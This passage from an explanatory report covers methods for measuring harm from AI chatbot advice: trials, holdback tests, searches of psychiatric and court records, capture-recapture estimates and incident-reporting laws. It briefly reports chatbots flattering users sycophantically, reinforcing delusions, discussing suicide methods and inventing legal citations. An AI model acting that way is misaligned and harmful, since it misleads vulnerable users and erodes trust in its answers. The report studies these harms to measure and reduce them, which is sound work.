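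The offer reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. It raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Dividing by 0.17 gives a fall of 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of 16 points in testing among patients who used the chatbot. In the conversation logs, the chatbot usually added warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the time, which may explain both changes.

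Doctors who had seen several patients with access to the chatbot might have started to treat all their patients differently. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had also picked a third of the doctors at random and given none of their patients the link. Patients without the link got similar treatment from both groups of doctors, so there was no sign of such an effect.

Without the trial, probably nobody would have noticed this change. A patient who leaves without antibiotics doesn't know that she would have got them if she hadn't used the chatbot. But the trial doesn't show whether the change hurt anyone. Overprescribing is common in China, so many patients may have been better off without the drugs, while others may have missed a treatment they needed. Patients with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. They may have recovered or gone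 elsewhere, or the difference may be due to chance.

Google tested a chatbot on people preparing for real appointments, but the trial had no group without AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 5,960 US adults to one of two Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbots, one with detailed instructions for preparing patients and the other with minimal instructions. Among users who rated their conversation, 74% felt well prepared after using the detailed version, compared with 57% after using the other.

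It also shows how quickly a large trial can shrink. Only 802 of the 5,960 people had a conversation that the researchers could analyse, and the researchers received follow-up answers two weeks later about just 95 conversations. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but the people who stay until the end may differ between the groups, especially if one version annoys more people than the other.

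### Holdbacks and A/B tests

A provider can run much larger trials. It can run A/B tests of two versions, or a random holdback, where it launches a feature but keeps it from a small random group of users. Both designs assume that the groups don't influence each other and that the provider learns about outcomes equally well in each group. A holdback also assumes that people without the feature don't get it elsewhere, because if they use a rival's chatbot instead, the test compares two chatbots.

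*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a test in which Alibaba randomly chose which of 5,940 new customer service workers would get an AI assistant and which would go without. The test ran for four weeks in early 2024, and everyone got the assistant the day after it ended. Four weeks was long enough to measure the workers' performance, but a provider looking for harms that develop slowly would need to keep a group without the assistant for much longer.

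OpenAI has compared versions of ChatGPT for their effects on people's lives. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used different configurations for 28 days, while researchers measured loneliness, socialising and dependence. But commercial A/B tests often measure engagement. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a three-week test in which developers compared two versions of their conversational assistant, with about 6,700 users each. The new version kept more users, and the time people spent talking to it didn't change, but neither result shows whether its advice was safer.

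Researchers outside the companies can ask people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which some US ChatGPT users had to give up AI assistants for a set period. The researchers checked compliance by looking for new messages in these users' ChatGPT accounts, including messages sent from other devices. People who gave up AI became less lonely and had more contact with others.

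This result and the experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. A chat may comfort someone for an evening and still take time away from friends over several weeks. Giving up AI also isn't the same as never having used it, and the people who agree to give it up may not be typical.

### Staggered releases, outages and bans

If a provider releases a feature in one region before another, researchers can compare how outcomes change in the two places. Suppose a chatbot starts giving legal advice in one region in January and in another in June. By May, late eviction appeals have risen from 30 to 36 per 10,000 tenants in the first region and from 28 to 31 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 6 − 3 = 3 late appeals per 10,000 tenants.

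This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that appeals would have risen equally in both regions if neither had got the feature. That may be false if the provider starts where demand is highest, so choosing the order of regions at random would be better. The gap between releases also has to be long enough for harm to appear, and some rollouts are too fast for this. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, reached everyone in about a day.

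*Beyond Code* (2025) uses the same method to study Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which the government imposed on 31 March 2023 because of privacy concerns. It compares software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot still worked in Italy during the ban, so the study estimates the effect of losing ChatGPT, not of losing all AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users' output fell sharply but soon recovered, apparently because they found ways round the block. Use of Tor, software that can hide a user's location, rose after the ban. If many people get round a ban, the measured effect will be smaller than the effect of losing access.

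These studies measured work, but researchers could use the same method to look for changes in harm from advice. Dilution would be a more serious problem, because they would probably have only national figures. If one Italian in 50 had been asking ChatGPT for health advice, even a ban that nobody could avoid would change the national rate of harm by only a fiftieth of its effect on those users.

An outage lasts only hours, so it could reveal only harms that appear quickly. Researchers would also have to assume that its timing was unrelated to the outcome, which could be false if systems tend to fail when unusually many people need them. And some users would wait and ask their question later.

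### How many people does a trial need?

Serious harms are probably rare, so a trial has to be large to detect them. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes without the AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm if the AI has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

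If the AI raises the rate from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000, p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0015. The expression in square brackets is about 0.0025, and the squared difference is 0.00000025. Dividing the first by the second gives about 10,000, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 78,000 people per group. The researchers would expect about 78 bad outcomes in the group without the AI and 117 in the group with it. The table shows how the required group size changes with the rates.

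| Bad outcomes per 1,000 without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 7,700 |
| 1 | 2 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 78,000 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 million |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 7.8 million |

An encouragement design needs far more people. Suppose that using the AI raises the risk from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000, but only a fifth of the people offered the AI use it because of the offer. The rate in the whole group then rises only to 1.1, so the trial needs about 1.6 million people per group. With the Sichuan hospital's take-up of 17%, it would need about 2.2 million per group. The hospital trial could be much smaller because it measured prescriptions and tests, which are common.

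The commercial test of the conversational assistant had 6,700 users per version. For a harm that normally affects one user in 1,000, a test of that size could have reliably detected an increase only if the new version had roughly tripled that rate. Sample size is less of a problem for OpenAI, because two groups of 78,000 would together be only about one in 5,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. The harder task is learning what happened to those users afterwards, which the logs rarely record.

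A provider could run a smaller trial by randomising people only when they ask a risky question. If 10 in 1,000 people who ask about chest pain have a bad outcome anyway, detecting a rise to 15 would take only 7,700 people per group. Including everyone who asks for recipes or help with code would add many people whom the advice about chest pain couldn't affect.

### The ethics of testing for harm

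If the AI raises the risk from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000, the trial with 78,000 people per group will harm about 39 people. But releasing the same AI to ten million people without a trial would harm about 5,000, and perhaps nobody would find out. This is a strong argument for testing, unless the researchers already have good reason to think one version is dangerous. In that case, they shouldn't give it to anyone just to measure the damage. An independent committee can check the results during the trial and stop it if one group is clearly doing worse.

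Providers routinely test different versions on users without asking each one. This is easier to defend when both versions seem safe than when a trial withholds help or follows people through their medical records. Those trials should normally require consent. But asking for consent may change the result, because people who have just read a warning about wrong answers may check the answers more carefully.

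Safety measures can also remove the harm that researchers want to measure, as the message screening did in the UK AI Security Institute's trial. Reiter describes another trial, in which doctors watched 100 patients use a Google chatbot before their appointments. The doctors never had to stop a session, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. These precautions were sensible, but trials that use them can't show how often people come to harm without them.

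### Measuring something more common

Researchers can make a trial smaller and safer by measuring an intermediate outcome, a more common event that comes before the harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people with chest pain who stay at home from 20% to 25%. A trial could detect that increase with about 1,100 people per group, and doctors could contact those who stayed at home before they came to harm.

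The intermediate outcome has to predict the harm, and some commonly used ones probably don't. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which describes a way to predict engagement with an AI assistant, warns that users may return within six hours because the answer was useful or because it wasn't. In Google's trial, patients' ratings of how well the chatbot had prepared them weren't significantly correlated with doctors' ratings of the same conversations.

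What people feel or intend may also differ from what they do. In a three-week trial of 1,364 US adults by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.5 compared with 5.7 on a seven-point scale). But both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. At the Chinese hospital, patients who had received the link to the chatbot said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice, yet they bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as other patients.

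Behaviour is therefore usually a better intermediate outcome than intention, but researchers still need to know how often the behaviour leads to harm. If the chatbot persuades an extra 50 in every 1,000 people with chest pain to stay at home, and staying at home seriously harms 2% of them, it causes one serious harm per 1,000 people. Researchers can't simply take the 2% from other patients who stayed at home, because the risk depends on whom the chatbot persuades. It would be lower if the chatbot mainly reassured people with mild symptoms, and could be much higher if it reassured people who were about to call an ambulance.

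## Can medical, court and other records reveal unreported cases?

A trial may need tens of thousands of people to detect a rare harm, but hospitals, courts and advice services already see many people who have come to harm. They come because they are ill, in debt or facing eviction. Researchers can ask everyone who comes in about AI use, or search the files for mentions of it. This is called active surveillance, and it can find a case even if the person never connected the harm with an AI answer. The table lists some places to look.

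| Place | Whom to ask, or what to search | What researchers might find |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | People who arrive late with a serious illness | False reassurance from a chatbot |
| Poison centres | Callers who took a dangerous substance or dose | AI advice to take it |
| Psychiatric services | New patients and clinical notes | Delusions or self-harm that a chatbot encouraged |
| Debt advisers | New clients | Loans or investments based on AI advice |
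| Tax authorities | People with mistakes in their returns | Wrong advice about allowances or deadlines |
| Courts | Late or faulty filings | Missed deadlines and invented law |

Poison centres can help detect harms that appear quickly. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a man in Japan who began vomiting within 30 minutes of eating mushrooms he had picked, which AI had told him were edible. If a centre asked every caller where they got the idea, it could count such cases instead of collecting anecdotes. Tax authorities could find slower and less obvious harms by auditing a random sample of returns. These audits will find mistakes that taxpayers never noticed, and auditors can then ask how those people prepared their returns.

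Researchers should ask everyone the same question, including people who came to no harm. Suppose 30% of heart attack patients who reached hospital late had first asked a chatbot about their symptoms. That would be little evidence that chatbots caused the delay if 30% of those who came promptly had also asked one. If only 20% of the prompt patients had, the odds of having asked a chatbot would be about 1.7 times as high among the late ones. Even then, people who dislike going to the doctor might be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to delay. Researchers also can't question patients who died at home.

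### Ten million psychiatric notes

Psychiatrists have gone furthest with this approach. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study by Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues, who searched the electronic records of psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. The records contained about 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

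Two researchers then read the notes separately and judged whether each was compatible with a harmful effect on the patient's mental health, such as a chatbot feeding a delusion or answering questions about suicide methods. They resolved disagreements by discussion. They found 38 patients whose notes met this description, or about one in 1,400. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their condition or for company.

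The rate of harm among chatbot users can't be calculated from the 38 patients, because nobody knows how many of the 53,974 patients used a chatbot. A case could appear only if the clinician learned of the chatbot use, chose to record it and used one of the search terms. A note that a patient "talks to Gemini all night" would not have matched. Only 0.23% of the patients had a matching note, so if even 5% had used a chatbot, the search found fewer than one in 20 of those users.

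Surveys suggest that many patients don't tell their clinicians they have used AI. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of US adolescents and young adults, 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 66% of the 383 people who answered the question hadn't told a health professional about their AI use.

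The Danish notes mentioned chatbots more often over time. Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of the technology, so trends in records can mislead in some of the same ways as trends in complaints. Reiter argues that data from health providers is probably the best way to get representative figures on chatbot harm. The records cover all kinds of patients, including those who would never write to an incident database. But they cover harms unevenly, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write down a delusion about ChatGPT than a patient's remark that it helped her skip meals.

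### A larger search at Vanderbilt

A newer US study looked for a narrower problem, psychosis linked with chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of them (0.013%) as cases.

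The Danish figure of 0.07% is more than five times the Vanderbilt figure, mostly because the Danish researchers counted many kinds of harm, whereas Bergson and colleagues counted only psychosis. The 11 Danish patients with delusions were 0.02% of the total, which is much closer to the Vanderbilt figure.

Bergson and colleagues also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no sign of having used it. Counting every psychotic patient whose notes mentioned AI would therefore have doubled the number of cases. Among the other 28, who had used a chatbot, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. It rarely set off new symptoms.

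Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which the researchers link to that model's sycophancy. Sycophancy may be part of the explanation, but chatbot use was also growing quickly and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it.

Better notes would make such searches more useful. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* points out that "uses ChatGPT" gives a clinician very little information. Its example of a better note includes how long the patient uses ChatGPT each day, what for, and whether it has changed any important beliefs or treatment decisions. If a hospital asked every new patient these questions, researchers could take a missing entry to mean that the patient doesn't use AI, and could compare users with non-users.

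### Invented citations in court

Invented case citations in court filings are unusually easy to find compared with other AI errors. Each citation names a particular judgment, so a lawyer can check whether it exists. The opponent has a strong reason to check, and a judge who discovers an invented case will often describe it in a public decision.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, collects these decisions through referrals, searches and automated extraction. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material and discussed this more than in passing. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Of the 1,492 US cases that the legal data company Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people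 representing themselves.

Some of these people were probably harmed by trusting a chatbot, and few would have thought of reporting it to the provider. But an invented citation doesn't prove that the chatbot changed the result. In one Australian case in the database, a man cited authorities that don't exist and lost his appeal. The court found no merit in his grounds, so he would probably have lost anyway.

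Even court records give only a minimum count of cases involving fake citations. In March 2025, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a US legal blog, described 11 such cases found through a legal database, only one of which came from a state trial court. State trial courts hear the vast majority of US cases, but their opinions rarely reach such databases. Opposing lawyers can also miss fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an immigration case, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which roughly half the cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist or came from a different court than he had claimed. At the hearing, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

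Subtler errors are more likely to escape detection. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in legal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. Their best system was good at spotting cases that don't exist but, using GPT-5, caught only 18% of wrong page references. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) writes that AI also sometimes makes arguments that quietly hurt the client. If a chatbot leaves out a tenant's best defence, she may lose even though every citation in her filing is real.

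Charlotin's quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about invented citations, although progress hasn't been steady. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting tasks to successive ChatGPT models, the best GPT-4o release from 2024 invented 1.2% of its citations, while GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented 6.6%.

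The latest totals are also incomplete. Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, so the database grew by 150 cases in the next six weeks. That is more than the 117 cases for the whole fourth quarter, which suggests that Charlotin was still adding older decisions. Judges may also have started to deal with fake citations in a single line of a decision, which would keep those decisions out of the database.

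Charlotin's database also lacks a denominator, and one is hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara, California, up from near zero in 2022. But the researchers found that one AI detector could flag from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They used filings from Charlotin's database to calibrate their estimate.

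### What happens where nobody checks

Scientific papers also contain citations, but no opposing lawyer checks them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes how Topaz and colleagues systematically checked biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Some of the fabricated references may have come from deliberate fraud instead of AI. Still, thousands had got past authors, reviewers and editors, and it took a systematic search to show how common they were.

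*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates how many references AI invented without having to identify which ones. It takes the rate of references that match no known work and subtracts the rate from before language models became common, when authors' typing errors already produced some unmatched references. Researchers could try this with other records, such as late eviction appeals, but appeals can rise for many reasons unrelated to chatbots, while invented references have fewer other explanations.

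Nobody can estimate harm from medical or financial advice by multiplying Charlotin's 2,334 cases by some factor, but the comparison shows how much a count depends on checking. Courts have trained opponents, public decisions and errors that anyone with the right database can verify, and they still miss cases. None of these is present when a saver turns down a pension on a chatbot's advice, so a list of known pension mistakes could be almost empty even if such mistakes were common.

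### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. The name comes from the way ecologists count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose a hospital finds 60 people harmed by AI advice in a city, a poison centre finds 40, and eight people are on both lists. Let N be the unknown total. The hospital found 8 of the poison centre's 40 cases, or 20%. If being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the hospital should also have found about 20% of all the cases:

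8 / 40 = 60 / N

N = 60 × 40 / 8 = 300

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 different people, so an estimated 208 are on neither.

The estimate depends heavily on the small number of people who appear on both lists. With five it would be 480, and with 12 it would be 200. Researchers also have to recognise when two entries describe the same person. If they failed to match two of the eight, they would estimate 400. Privacy rules make matching difficult. For example, the Danish researchers couldn't describe their 38 cases in detail because readers might have identified the patients.

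A more serious problem arises when one list takes cases from the other. Suppose the poison centre copies 12 cases from the hospital's list that it hadn't found itself. It now has 52 cases, 20 of which are also on the hospital's list. The estimate drops to 60 × 52 / 20 = 156, although the true total hasn't changed. The estimated number of people on neither list falls from 208 to 64. Even without copying, the estimate will be too low if some cases are easier for both the hospital and the poison centre to find, for instance because they are more severe.

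Lists of AI harms often draw on each other. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson merged their court cases with Charlotin's. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, covers the Danish study, so the monitor partly repeats what the psychiatrists found. The entry also describes the harm as proven, which the psychiatrists hadn't claimed.

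British courts are an example of how hard it is to find two suitable lists. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. Before using the formula, someone would have to match cases across the two lists and apply the same definition, period and area to both. The estimate would probably still be too low, because cases that reach a published judgment are easier for both the Bureau and Lee to find.

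Capture-recapture also can't estimate cases that had no chance of appearing on either list. If a chatbot also wrongly told 1,000 other people that they didn't qualify for a housing benefit, and none of them went to hospital or rang a poison centre, the lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 300. The 208 missing people are those whom the hospital or the poison centre could have found but didn't.

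### Did the answer cause the harm?

A file that mentions both a chatbot and an injury doesn't show that one caused the other. Drug safety researchers grade this link case by case. The World Health Organization's scale, which Contreras-Salinas and colleagues used for their eye drops, covers timing, other explanations and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. Roughly, a reaction is "possible" if the timing fits but an illness or another drug could also explain it. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the reaction eased after the patient stopped the drug. It is "certain" if nothing else can plausibly explain it and, where this test was necessary, it came back when the patient took the drug again.

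The timing of AI use can rule out some explanations for an illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication. His parents had noticed him becoming more secretive, and he had come to spend most evenings alone with an AI. His AI use seems to have begun after his first symptoms. If so, it can't have started the illness, though it may have made the illness harder to treat.

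Recovery after stopping is harder to interpret with a chatbot than with a drug. A patient who enters hospital may lose access to the chatbot, start medication and sleep properly in the same week, so her recovery doesn't show which of these helped. A relapse can be more informative. The woman who thought she could reach her dead brother had a second episode, which suggests that lack of sleep and her stimulant may have been enough to make her ill, although ChatGPT could still have made the first episode worse. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians likewise treated the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

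An AI case also needs evidence that the user received the answer and acted because of it. The transcript is the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote, including any warning, and it may show whether the user had already decided what to do. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. They could then check, for example, whether a delusion appeared in the medical notes before the patient first mentioned it to a chatbot.

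The weakest part of the evidence varies from case to case. In the bromide poisoning, blood tests left little doubt about what had made the man ill, but the doctors had only his account of what ChatGPT had told him. In a case of psychosis, the chat log may preserve the whole conversation while the cause of the illness remains uncertain. Researchers should therefore grade each link between the AI's answer and the harm separately and publish the number of cases at each grade, because a count that mixes possible and probable cases is hard to use. The 38 Danish cases were compatible with harm, which is closest to "possible".

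Omissions, such as not seeking care, are the hardest to judge because researchers have to show that the person would otherwise have got help. The transcript sometimes contains evidence of this. If a man types that he is about to call an ambulance and asks whether he really needs to, the chatbot tells him to rest, and he delays calling, the answer probably changed what he did. The same delay would be much harder to attribute to the chatbot if he had asked only what causes chest pain.

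## What can providers, regulators and researchers each observe?

Judging whether a chatbot's answer delayed a man's call for an ambulance requires both the transcript and his hospital record. The AI company has the transcript, the hospital has the record, and they have no routine way to combine them. Evidence about the other steps between a question and a report is divided in much the same way. In the table, "sees" means that a party has the records or collects them itself, and "infers" means that it has to estimate from samples or indirect signs.

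| Step | Provider | Regulator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ask (N) | Sees | Can't see without a legal order | Infers from surveys |
| The answer is wrong | Infers by grading a sample | Infers from audits | Infers from audits |
| The user acts on it | Infers if the user comes back | Can't see | Infers from follow-up surveys |
| Harm follows | Can't see, with rare exceptions | Infers from public records | Infers from trials and records |
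| The user notices | Infers if the user mentions it | Can't see | Infers from interviews |
| The user blames the answer | Sees only in complaints | Sees only in complaints | Infers from interviews |
| The user reports it | Sees its own complaints | Sees reports sent to it | Sees only public reports |

A regulator could also pay for the surveys and trials in the last column, and would then learn what researchers learn.

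Only providers see the exposure, N, and they can run far larger experiments than outsiders. But even a provider has to infer how many of its answers are wrong. It has the text of every answer about blood thinners, for example, but someone qualified has to read them to find the errors.

Providers, regulators and researchers don't routinely see the harm itself. A provider learns of it mainly from users who return and describe it, but a woman who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify for a housing benefit, and believes it, doesn't know she has a harm to report.

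### Conversations that providers delete or never receive

Suppose a provider deletes conversations after 30 days, and a tenant learns from the court after six weeks that she has missed her deadline. If she complains then, the provider can't check what its chatbot told her unless she kept a copy. Keeping conversations for longer would help, but it would put users at some risk, because deletion is one of the few protections they have. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the privacy rules for traditional medical care don't cover mainstream chatbots, and that companies might use health conversations for advertising, sell them or lose them in a breach.

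A provider can avoid part of this conflict by grading a random sample of answers before it deletes them and keeping only the totals. It could then estimate the share of wrong answers but couldn't connect them with outcomes that appear later. To trace the outcomes of pension mistakes, it would have to ask some users for permission to keep their conversations for decades.

AI companies may also be unable to see conversations in products that their business customers build. When a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on an AI company's model, for example, the contract may forbid the AI company to read or keep the messages. The pharmacy has the conversation and may also know which medicines the customer bought afterwards. It may be better placed than anyone to link answers with outcomes, though it would have its own reasons not to disclose bad results.

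When people run a model on their own computers, no company sees their conversations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, expected most people to prefer hosted versions of these models, because running a model locally takes suitable hardware and some expertise. The hosting companies could report on how people use them. Those reports would probably cover most conversations, but they would miss some people who run a model at home because they want to ask something private.

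### Would one wrong answer trigger a report?

Several laws require AI companies to report incidents. Two example cases are the woman who loses her housing benefit and a man who suffers heart damage after a chatbot tells him his chest pain can wait.

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Would either case trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days | Probably not |
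| US medical-device reporting | Makers of medical devices | 30 days | His might, if the chatbot is a medical device |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained models | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most heavily trained models | 72 hours | No |

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, mostly those intended for particular purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. A system that a public authority used to decide who gets housing benefit would be high-risk, but a general chatbot that told the woman not to bother applying probably wouldn't be, even though she would lose the same benefit.

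The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. Article 73 had a start date of 2 August 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards.

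Even then, the reporting duty is a form of passive monitoring, backed by a penalty, because the deadline starts only when the provider learns of the incident. A provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. If the man with heart damage never mentions the chatbot, the provider never becomes aware and the 15 days never begin.

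The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform in use. This is closer to active surveillance, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. How close it comes will depend partly on guidance that the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. The guidance might require providers to follow up a sample of users, or it might let them comply by counting complaints and error messages.

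In the US, a medical-device maker must report when it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Whether a chatbot is a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. An app sold to diagnose heart disease could be one. According to DeVerna and colleagues, this system doesn't cover consumer chatbots, even though many people ask them questions they once took to a doctor. Even if it did, the woman's loss wouldn't count, because it isn't an injury.

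The two state laws are about disasters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A developer wouldn't have to report that its chatbot gave 5,000 people the same dangerous advice about chest pain, because the harm would come from 5,000 separate conversations and involve none of these things.

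New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but they exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish an anonymised summary from 2027 (CalMatters, 2025), and New York will do so from 2028.

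Both laws require developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new model. This minor requirement could help with ordinary wrong answers. Someone could use it to complain about tax advice, for example, though the developer wouldn't have to count the complaint or pass it on.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can require companies to provide information without waiting for users to report harm. In September 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' negative effects before and after release. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply. The answers could show whether any of the companies follows up with its users. But the study focuses on children, teenagers and companion chatbots,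 so it may contain little about medicines or money.

In June, Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* that the findings of the FTC's study of the chatbot industry were still to come. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told them that lawmakers needed empirical evidence for a debate that revolved around anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The FTC may not be able to supply much of that evidence. It can make companies hand over their measurements, but it can't get a figure for how often users act on wrong answers if none of them has measured it.

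The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms in October 2026, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. According to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC is seeking marketing materials and internal documents. The agency also wants records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). Wrong answers to ordinary questions may therefore be a small part of the investigation.

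The EU's AI Office has broader powers on paper. Under the July amendments, it supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can demand information, inspect offices and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also order a company to keep data, which could prevent the deletion of conversations that might be evidence. But it may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, and a wrong answer about housing benefit doesn't in itself break the Act, so the Office would probably need to suspect a separate breach before it could demand the logs.

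### Reasons not to look

These rules can make it convenient for a provider not to know about harms. Article 73's deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware of an incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Subpoenas can obtain only documents that exist, so a company that never surveyed its users about harm would have no survey to hand over. If it ran one and found that 500 users a month had delayed urgent care because of its chatbot, regulators and injured users' lawyers could ask for the results.

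Stricter liability could make providers more or less willing to study harm from their answers. DeVerna and colleagues describe a preliminary ruling from May 2026, in which a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about certain publishers. The court treated the claims as Google's own and held it responsible for them even though it advised users to check the results. If courts took the same view of medical advice, providers would have more reason to prevent harm, but also more to lose from a study that found it. A legislature could protect providers' own safety studies from use in lawsuits, as US law does for some confidential safety reports by hospitals, but injured users might then lose their best evidence.

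Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, such as OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update. But they choose what to include. When OpenAI announced that it had reduced substandard answers, it didn't say how common they were. DeVerna and colleagues argue that a company reporting on itself decides which harms are worth reporting, and that nobody should expect it to report against its own interest. A Stanford group found that only three of 13 companies regularly produced incident reports, according to CalMatters.

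### Donated conversations and public datasets

Researchers can't collect conversations directly from AI companies, but they can ask users to donate them, since the major chatbots let people download their own history. A researcher can have experts grade the answers and then ask the donor what happened next, which no provider's log shows. This method can also find harms that donors don't know about. For example, a woman might donate a year of conversations without suspecting that they include a wrong answer about her housing benefit.

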